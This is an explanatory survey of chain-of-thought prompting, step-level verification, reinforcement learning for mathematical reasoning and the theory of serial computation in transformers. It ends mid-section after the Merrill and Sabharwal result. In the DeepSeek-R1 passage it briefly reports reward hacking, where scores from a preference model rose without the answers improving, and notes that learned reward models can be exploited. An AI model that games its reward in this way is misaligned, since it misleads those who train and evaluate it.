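# Chain-of-thought prompting and step-level verification in mathematical reasoning by language models

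## Language models, mathematical problems and written solutions

Chain-of-thought prompting uses the wording of a request, or examples in it, to get a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Step-level verification means judging that reasoning one step at a time, usually with a second model. A step is one unit of a written solution, typically a line or a short paragraph. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator, and any model that scores or judges them is called a verifier.

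Researchers developed chain-of-thought prompting and step-level verification largely on mathematics because many mathematical problems have a single right answer, which makes it easy to count how often a model reaches it. But a right answer is only weak evidence that the reasoning is correct, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end on the right number. A solution with a wrong answer may also be sound until its last line.

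### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a digit or two, or a punctuation mark. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the computation. The model therefore writes a solution from left to right, and all the earlier text influences what comes next. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the model has no built-in way to correct an error during a long calculation, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. Newer models often write a correction later in the solution, but the error stays in the text they are continuing.

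Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, and a number called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and at temperature T the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, "15" with a score of 2 and "14" with a score of 0. It writes "15" about 88% of the time at T = 1, about 95% at T = 0.7, and about 73% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%, and researchers write T = 0 to mean that the model always chooses that token. Cobbe and colleagues used T = 0 when the model had one guess at each problem and T = 0.7 when it had a hundred. At T = 0, all hundred guesses would have been the same solution, and any method that picks the best of many solutions needs them to differ.

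The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write. It can be a question alone or a question preceded by a few solved examples, which is called a few-shot prompt. If two word problems with worked solutions come before a third problem, the most likely continuation is a third solution in the same layout. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. Changing a prompt therefore takes almost no effort, and its effect lasts only while the prompt remains in the model's input.

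Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen collection such as solved problems. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each token of the example solution is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the largest with 175 billion weights, on 7,500 school problems. They estimated, by an extrapolation they admitted was naive, that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights, some 57,000 times as many, to solve 80% of the test problems this way. Other methods have since passed 80% with far smaller models.

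Reinforcement learning does not require example solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a reward function scores each one numerically, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For mathematics, the reward can simply be 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, explain that this approach is appealing because a computer can score huge numbers of attempts without a person reading any of them. The training objective is to maximise the expected reward E[R(q, a)] over problems q and the model's attempts a.

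One widely used procedure is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each attempt an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

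### Problems with answers and problems without

The simplest problems in this literature are grade-school word problems, and the standard collection is GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. It holds about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Hired writers composed the problems and wrote the solutions in ordinary sentences. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and sixteen people share them equally. The batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Solutions take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them. These errors hardly mattered in 2021, but they matter for models that get nearly everything right, because a flaw in the problem may then be mistaken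 for a flaw in the model.

Competition problems are harder but still end in a short answer. The MATH dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, draws on American high-school contests. Cobbe and colleagues considered it too difficult to be a good measure of progress for models at the time. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has fifteen questions, each answered by a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has about a one in a thousand chance of being right. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, both from 2024, contain problems at the level of national and international olympiads, and OlympiadBench also includes physics. Marking these answers is mostly mechanical, but the marking program has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number.

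Unlike problems that ask for an answer, proof problems state the conclusion in advance. For example, a problem might ask for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. A good proof writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them to get 2(a + b + 1), and observes that this is a multiple of 2. A bad proof notes that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and concludes that the sum is always even. Both end with the same sentence. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanPRM* that a proof has no final answer to check and is correct only if every step follows from the ones before it.

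A computer can do that checking for some proofs. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people, and now models, write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check. Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small trusted program at its core, has checked it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers compiled and checked it within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal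 model.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results in that October release came with a complete Lean proof. Somebody has to read the arguments for the rest, and small errors can invalidate them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions three papers without Lean code that were retracted because of a sign error. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues described verification as "a simpler task than generation in general". That is probably still true of grade-school word problems, but models now write long prose proofs faster than anyone can check them, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe step-by-step checking as a growing bottleneck.

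### One problem, four solutions

A small problem shows what the checking involves. Maya has 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 9 pencils. How many are left? A model might write these four solutions.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final answer | Where the arithmetic fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 9 = 15 | 15, right | nowhere |
| B | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 9 = 14 | 14, wrong | step 2 |
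| C | 4 × 6 = 26 | 26 − 9 = 15 | 15, right | steps 1 and 2 |
| D | 4 × 6 = 26 | 26 − 9 = 17 | 17, wrong | step 1 |

Anyone who knows that the answer is 15 can check whether a solution's final answer is right without reading the working. A and C pass this check, and B and D fail. In C, the model multiplied wrongly and then subtracted wrongly, and the two errors happened to cancel. Real models also produce solutions like C. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training solutions by final answer alone, and acknowledged that some of those labelled correct had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

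If every step must be right, only A passes. B is correct until its last line, while C goes wrong in its first. D is harder to judge because its second step, 26 − 9 = 17, is valid arithmetic on a number that should not be there. Whether that step counts as correct depends on the rule for judging steps, and researchers have adopted different rules.

The difference between these two questions matters for training. Suppose the four solutions form one group in GRPO, with a reward of 1 for answering 15 and 0 otherwise. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so A and C get an advantage of +1 and B and D get −1. In the usual set-up, every token of a solution gets the same advantage. The update therefore pushes the model towards "4 × 6 = 26" in C as strongly as towards "4 × 6 = 24" in A, and away from the correct first line of B. Much of this should average out over many samples,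 since a wrong product seldom leads to 15, but a reward based only on the answer is still the same for A and C.

A verifier may well fail to notice that the steps of C are wrong. For instance, it might work out 15 for itself, see 15 at the end of the solution and approve the whole thing. The same shortcut would lead it to reject D, correctly, without finding the bad multiplication. A right verdict on a solution is therefore weak evidence that the verifier followed the reasoning. A stricter test is to have the verifier label every step.

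Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four commercial models to mark each step of 200 proofs as correct or incorrect. Half of the proofs contained an error. A model succeeded on a proof only if every mark was right. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80% of the proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 78%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 75% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72%. All four models failed on 26 of the proofs.

Errors in the labels may partly explain the four models' low scores. The labels came from Lean together with a model that separated mathematical errors from slips in the Lean code, but did so imperfectly. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 re-examine 30 steps that the same process had flagged in each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, and it judged 13 of the 30 sound in each class. The four models may therefore judge steps somewhat better than their scores suggest, but it is hard to say by how much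 while the labels are in doubt.

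## Chain of thought and the ways of eliciting it

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. If a model solves the pencil problem by writing 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 15, and then gives 15 as its answer, the two lines of arithmetic are a chain of thought. If it wrote the same lines after the answer, they would be an explanation. Because a model writes from left to right, only reasoning written before the answer can influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models reason only after answering, and the models scored about the same as they did with no reasoning.

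The definition does not require the reasoning to be correct. Solutions A and C are both chains of thought, even though C contains two errors that cancel.

The idea of having a model write out intermediate steps is older than the term "chain of thought". Wei and colleagues credit it to Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to solve word problems through steps in ordinary language, when other researchers were using formal languages. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues instead fine-tuned an existing model on the written solutions in GSM8K. The same year, Nye and colleagues had language models predict the output of Python programs by first writing the intermediate results line by line, on what they called a scratchpad. This worked better than predicting the output directly, and the same approach let models add numbers of up to ten digits. Training on written solutions is expensive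 because people have to write thousands of good ones.

### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues showed that a handful of worked solutions in the prompt could be enough to elicit a chain of thought. An ordinary few-shot prompt contains pairs of questions and answers. They added the reasoning between each question and its answer.

In a well-known example of chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a sample question about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first shows that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question, about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Given the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. Given the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 =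 9, and answered 9.

The researchers wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four collections of word problems, including GSM8K. For a fifth collection, AQuA, which is multiple choice, they used four different examples. They tested five families of models (GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google) at temperature 0. The table shows some of their GSM8K results. The GPT-3 sizes are the researchers' best guess.

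| Model | Weights | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Adding chains of thought to the eight examples in the prompt raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best score was 55%, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the several thousand GSM8K training problems and adding a verifier to choose among its solutions. Prompting therefore did slightly better with far fewer examples, but PaLM has three times as many weights as GPT-3, so the results don't give a clean comparison of prompting and fine-tuning.

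Small models did worse with chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense and often never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters, though in their figures it tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. The gain also depended on how many steps the problems needed. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the method on a set of one-step problems, but rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on a set that needs several steps.

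To test whether the results depended on the particular eight examples, two other members of the team wrote their own reasoning for the same questions, and the team also tried a terser style and three random sets of examples from GSM8K's training problems. The largest LaMDA model scored between 11.1% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these prompts, compared with 6.5% without reasoning. So the method does not depend on one person's wording, although the wording can matter a good deal. On a task about tracking coin flips, one writer's examples gave 99.6% accuracy and another's gave 71.4%. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

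The team also read 50 GSM8K solutions in which the largest LaMDA model had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in nearly all of them. In the paper's main text they reported that two were right by coincidence, but in the appendix they reported only one. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

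This result was encouraging but limited. LaMDA solved only about one in seven GSM8K problems, presumably the easier ones, and a free numerical answer is hard to get right by chance. Wei and colleagues expected more lucky answers on multiple-choice questions. They also graded leniently: one solution they accepted, about the windows in two houses, gives the number in each house as 6, then 8, then 12, before reaching the correct total of 20. Someone grading it line by line might well have rejected it.

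### Other ways of asking

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. This raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight examples that gave only answers, the same model reached only 15.6%. With Wei and colleagues' eight examples, which included reasoning, it reached 48.7% in this experiment, and with both those examples and the phrase it reached 51.5%.

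The phrase contains no information about the problem or how to solve it, so the model must already have had the ability to reason in this way. The exact words are not special either. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a feature (a recurring pattern of activity inside the network) that is active when Llama-3.1-8B reasons in writing. Prompts such as "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" also activated it and led to similar accuracy on GSM8K.

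Chain-of-thought prompting tends to fail on problems harder than the examples in the prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) proposed splitting such problems up. The model first lists simpler subproblems, guided by examples of how to do so. It then solves them in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next subproblem. If Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, the model first works out how many Anna has, then how many they have together.

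Least-to-most prompting has the largest advantage over chain-of-thought prompting on long problems. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The examples in the prompt had two or three words. On lists of four words, chain-of-thought prompting succeeded 84.2% of the time and least-to-most prompting 94.0%. On lists of twelve words, the success rates were 31.8% and 74.0%, and giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples instead of two raised its rate only to 38.4%. This task favours least-to-most prompting because a list of words always splits up in the same way. With a word problem, finding the right subproblems can be most of the difficulty.

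A model can also write its reasoning as a program, an approach that Gao et al. and Chen et al. both proposed in 2022. The examples in the prompt pair each question with a short piece of Python code, the model writes code for the new question, and the computer runs it to get the answer. For Maya's pencils, the model might set boxes to 4, pencils per box to 6 and pencils given away to 9, then write a line that multiplies and subtracts. Because the computer does the arithmetic, the model could not make the mistake in solution B, where 24 − 9 came out as 14. But it could still write code that adds the 9 instead of subtracting it, and the computer would run that code and return a wrong answer.

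Wei and colleagues had models reason in words and used Python to recalculate the equations. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.6% for the largest PaLM model and from 46.9% to 49.6% for GPT-3. Most of the remaining errors evidently came from setting up the wrong calculations. Arithmetic was a bigger obstacle for weaker models. With Python, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 improved from 12.5% to 28.3% on SVAMP, another set of word problems.

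### From prompting to training

A prompt has to ask for reasoning every time, and examples take up space in it. Training the model to reason by default avoids this, but requires worked solutions to train on. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes these solutions itself.

STaR needs a set of problems with known answers and a few worked examples. The model attempts every problem with a chain-of-thought prompt. STaR then fine-tunes the model on the attempts that reach the right answer and repeats the cycle with the improved model. This alone would teach the model nothing about the problems it always fails, so for those STaR provides the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning reaches that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint.

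The filter checks only final answers, so solution C would pass and the model would then train on the false step 4 × 6 = 26. The hints increase this risk because a model given the answer can write plausible but invalid steps that lead to it.

Reinforcement learning also makes use of the failures. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started from a model that had only been pretrained and skipped the usual fine-tuning on solved examples, on the theory that human ways of reasoning might hold the model back (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). It prompted the model to put a reasoning process between one pair of markers and an answer between another, but did not describe how to reason.

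The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the markers. DeepSeek used no learned reward model at this stage, for either answers or steps, because the generator could learn to exploit it. Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. Each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens at first and to 65,536 after update 8,200, when accuracy and response length both jumped.

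Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The solutions also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly rechecked earlier steps and tried other approaches when one failed. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages:

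1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to follow and slightly less accurate.
3. Another round of fine-tuning, on reasoning solutions that the team had sampled and filtered and on other material such as writing tasks.
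4. A last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Rewards from a model of human preferences came in only for the final 400 of its 1,700 updates, because longer use led to reward hacking, meaning that the score went up without the answers getting better.

R1 therefore did learn from examples of reasoning. The claim that long reasoning can appear without them rests on R1-Zero.

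Researchers disagree about how much of that reasoning was new. Pretraining data may contain a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, and reinforcement learning may mostly make a model more likely to start it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested this on Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. They fixed the first two tokens of every reply, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay", and let the model generate the rest. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

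Reinforcement learning had made the opening "Okay" more common, raising its probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in one run. From the third token on, the models before and after training made nearly the same predictions when given the same text. Longer replies do not explain the gain in accuracy. Some other openings doubled the length of replies but lowered accuracy, and "Okay" kept its advantage when the researchers cut all replies to the same length.

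Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of the training data and retrained the model. When its replies started with "Chicken", the model then scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. In another run, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". The model then scored 17% when told to "Think duck duck goose" and 15% when told to "Think step by step". All these scores are low because the retraining was short. A phrase seems able to trigger reasoning just because it appeared next to reasoning in the training data, regardless of its meaning.

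This evidence is good for Olmo but weaker for models in general. A two-token opening also raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%, but the researchers found none that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and they did not test DeepSeek's much larger base model. GPT-3 responded to "Let's think step by step" in 2022, when machine-written reasoning can hardly have been common in training data, so it must have learned the association from text written by people.

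### What a step-by-step prompt still adds

Most recent models have had some training on worked solutions, and many write out their reasoning unprompted. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the current flagship models, produce a long chain of thought before every answer, though some let the user switch this off. Prompting for a chain of thought therefore makes less difference than it once did. There were early signs of this in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), which repeated the comparison between prompting with and without chain of thought on several models and test sets. The largest gain from chain-of-thought prompting was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant.

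*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K with three models from 2024. Llama is a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5 had more training on reasoning, and Mathstral specializes in mathematics. The last column gives the best result with any number of examples from GSM8K's training problems.

| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best with human-written examples |
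|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |

The phrase raised Llama's score by 14 points and the others' by about two. Llama's result also shows how far the size threshold for benefiting from chain-of-thought prompting has fallen, since in 2022 such prompting made models with 8 billion weights less accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this shift to better methods and to fine-tuning on chains of thought.

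The worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract the model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. They also found that nearly all of the loss disappeared when the examples were Mathstral's own solutions, which fits this explanation.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) concluded that for strong models the examples in the prompt mainly show how to lay out the answer. Common scoring programs took the last number in a reply as the answer and missed answers the model had put in a box, which made prompts without examples look worse than they were. Once this was corrected, examples rarely helped the stronger models, even when they came from DeepSeek-R1. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference for the largest Qwen2.5 model. Older and weaker models such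 as Llama-2-7B still benefited from them.

The way answers are marked can greatly change a model's score. In Pushkin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 with one example scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in GSM8K's format and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final number.

Asking reasoning models to think step by step appears not to improve their accuracy. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight ways of prompting on ten sets of multiple-choice questions in mathematics and other subjects, such as medicine. Across eight ordinary models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%. More elaborate prompts, which had the model make a plan or invent similar problems first, did no better. Across four reasoning models, average accuracy was 70.8% without the step-by-step request and 70.7% with it. Switching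 on a model's built-in reasoning could raise accuracy far more than any change in wording. GPT-5.4 gained 12.7 points this way, though Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1.

Prompting a model to reason can also lower its score. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning and required answers in JSON, a strict data format. At one difficulty level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7%. At the hardest level, it lowered most of the open models' scores by 14 to 27 points, largely because the extra text kept them from producing valid JSON. Mistral-7B's share of valid replies fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

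Written reasoning may still help even when a prompt for it adds little, because models often reason without being asked, even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. The first asked for the final answer without any working. The second wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. When 29 open models were asked for the answer alone on GSM8K, 43% of their replies ran past 16 tokens, and about 63% of those contained reasoning.

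The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends greatly on the baseline. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, by 2.7 points compared with asking it to answer directly, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to. The model's built-in reasoning was off in both cases.

A short calculation accounts for most of the gap. Let C be the accuracy with a chain of thought, F the accuracy of forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that run long. If the long answers are as accurate as C and the short ones as accurate as F, the accuracy of requested answers is

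R ≈ wC + (1 − w)F, which gives C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F).

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The assumption is only roughly true. For the open models on MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers to the same questions.

In many published comparisons, the model probably reasoned even when asked for a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. Preet and colleagues' ordinary models may also have reasoned in their direct answers, in which case written reasoning helped them more than the 4.4 points suggest. The way of asking for a direct answer already mattered in 2022, when Kojima and colleagues tested their phrase on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The phrase appeared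 to raise the score by 42 points with one wording of the request for an answer and to lower it by 2 points with another.

Measuring what reasoning adds is getting harder because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch it off. Users must either ask for only the answer, and may get reasoning anyway, or find a way to write the start of the model's reply themselves.

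## Why written steps help and whether the model relies on them

Researchers have three main explanations for why models do better when they write out their reasoning. The extra tokens may give the model more computation, because the network runs again for every token it writes. The steps may break the problem into easier parts. Or writing about the problem may bring relevant knowledge into the text, where the model can use it. All three could be true. To separate them, researchers change the steps and see how the answers change.

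### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues tested three altered versions of their prompt. In the first, each example showed only an equation before the answer. In the second, each example showed a row of dots instead, one for each character in the equation. In the third, the full reasoning came after the answer. The table gives the results for the largest LaMDA model on three sets of word problems and on joining the last letters of two words.

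| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 30.7% | 43.6% | 0.0% |

The dots did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that extra computation alone is enough. But the test was weak. The model wrote only one dot for each character in the equation, far fewer than the number of words in a chain of thought, and it had not been trained to use dots.

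Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. If the examples worked only by triggering recall of relevant knowledge, it should hardly matter whether the reasoning came before or after the answer. Recall could still play a part, though, because the model's own sentences might bring up useful facts, and in this version they came too late to affect the answer.

The equations helped on easy problems, giving most of the gain from full reasoning on SVAMP and about half of it on MAWPS, but they gave none on GSM8K, where the wording is harder to turn into a single formula. In one problem, Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes, scores 4 points in the first 20 and scores 25% more in the second 20. Asked for an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. The equation happens to equal 9, the right answer, but the model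 also got the arithmetic wrong. With a chain of thought, it first worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half and then added 4 and 5. This supports the view that chains of thought help by breaking a problem into parts, since the model could handle each part of the question but could not translate all of it at once.

### When dots do help

Filler tokens are dots or other text that carries no information about the problem. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested them more fairly by replacing a 175-billion-parameter model's chains of thought with dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and it fell slightly on a couple of them.

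A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can nevertheless learn to use dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small one, with four layers and 34 million weights, to decide whether a list contains three entries whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. The entries 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots between the list and the answer, but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

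Dots suit this problem because the work splits into independent parts. Each dot's position in the network can add up one pair of entries. In the next layer, each position can search for a third entry that completes the triple, and the answer token only has to check whether any position found one. The model had difficulty learning to do this. It needed training on written solutions that go through the pairs in a fixed order, and it did not learn to use dots from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that the language models of the time would benefit from dots.

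Some later models answer more accurately when given filler text in place of written steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested this by putting dots, counting or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%, although neither had special training with it. The gains were smaller on other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Qwen 3 480B improved a little on a spelling task and not at all on addition.

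So extra computation is part of the explanation, at least for some recent models, and the negative results from 2022 and 2023 no longer hold in general. Brauer and colleagues also examined the models with the logit lens, which converts a layer's internal state into the token the model would produce if the network stopped there. At the filler dots, the lens showed intermediate values that the model never wrote down. These values appeared in the same order, from earlier to later layers, as when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give the model more room for its usual single pass, while written steps let it do one piece of work after another.

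When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact addition wrong despite the dots, the same method usually found both facts inside the network but not the sum. This is some evidence that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

### The argument from serial computation

There is a theoretical reason to expect written steps to do more than dots. The argument goes like this:

1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Within a layer it works on all positions in parallel, so the number of operations it can do one after another in a single pass is limited, however long the problem is.
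2. A model that answers immediately has to produce the answer from a single pass over the problem.
3. Some problems need a sequence of dependent operations that gets longer as the problem does.
4. When the model writes a token, that token becomes input for the next pass, which can start from the result.
5. Each written token can therefore extend the sequence of operations, and enough of them allow the model to solve problems that it could not solve in one pass.

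Dots don't satisfy the fourth premise, because every dot is the same and feeding one back gives the next pass no information about what the last one computed. Extra dots therefore add parallel computation but not serial computation. By the same argument, computation and decomposition are hard to separate, because written tokens can add serial computation only if they carry intermediate results.

The third premise is the least secure. Researchers state it in terms of classes of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, and a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in this class. NC¹ allows depth to grow slowly, with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, and the main impossibility results assume this.

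Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two basic tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations. They worked modulo a prime, so there are finitely many numbers and each can be one token. They also assumed that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ and that the transformer stores its numbers with about log n bits, where n is the input length. Under these assumptions, for any depth L and any polynomial Q, there is some n at which no transformer with L layers and width at most Q(n) can answer every arithmetic problem directly. The same holds for the equations.

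For any length n, a transformer with five layers and a width that does not grow with n can correctly solve all arithmetic expressions up to that length by writing out the steps. For equations, four layers are enough. The solutions look much like a person's working, with one operation per line and the rest of the expression copied down.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many steps it takes. Let t(n) be the number of tokens the model may write before answering a problem of length n, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can then solve. They proved that

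TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

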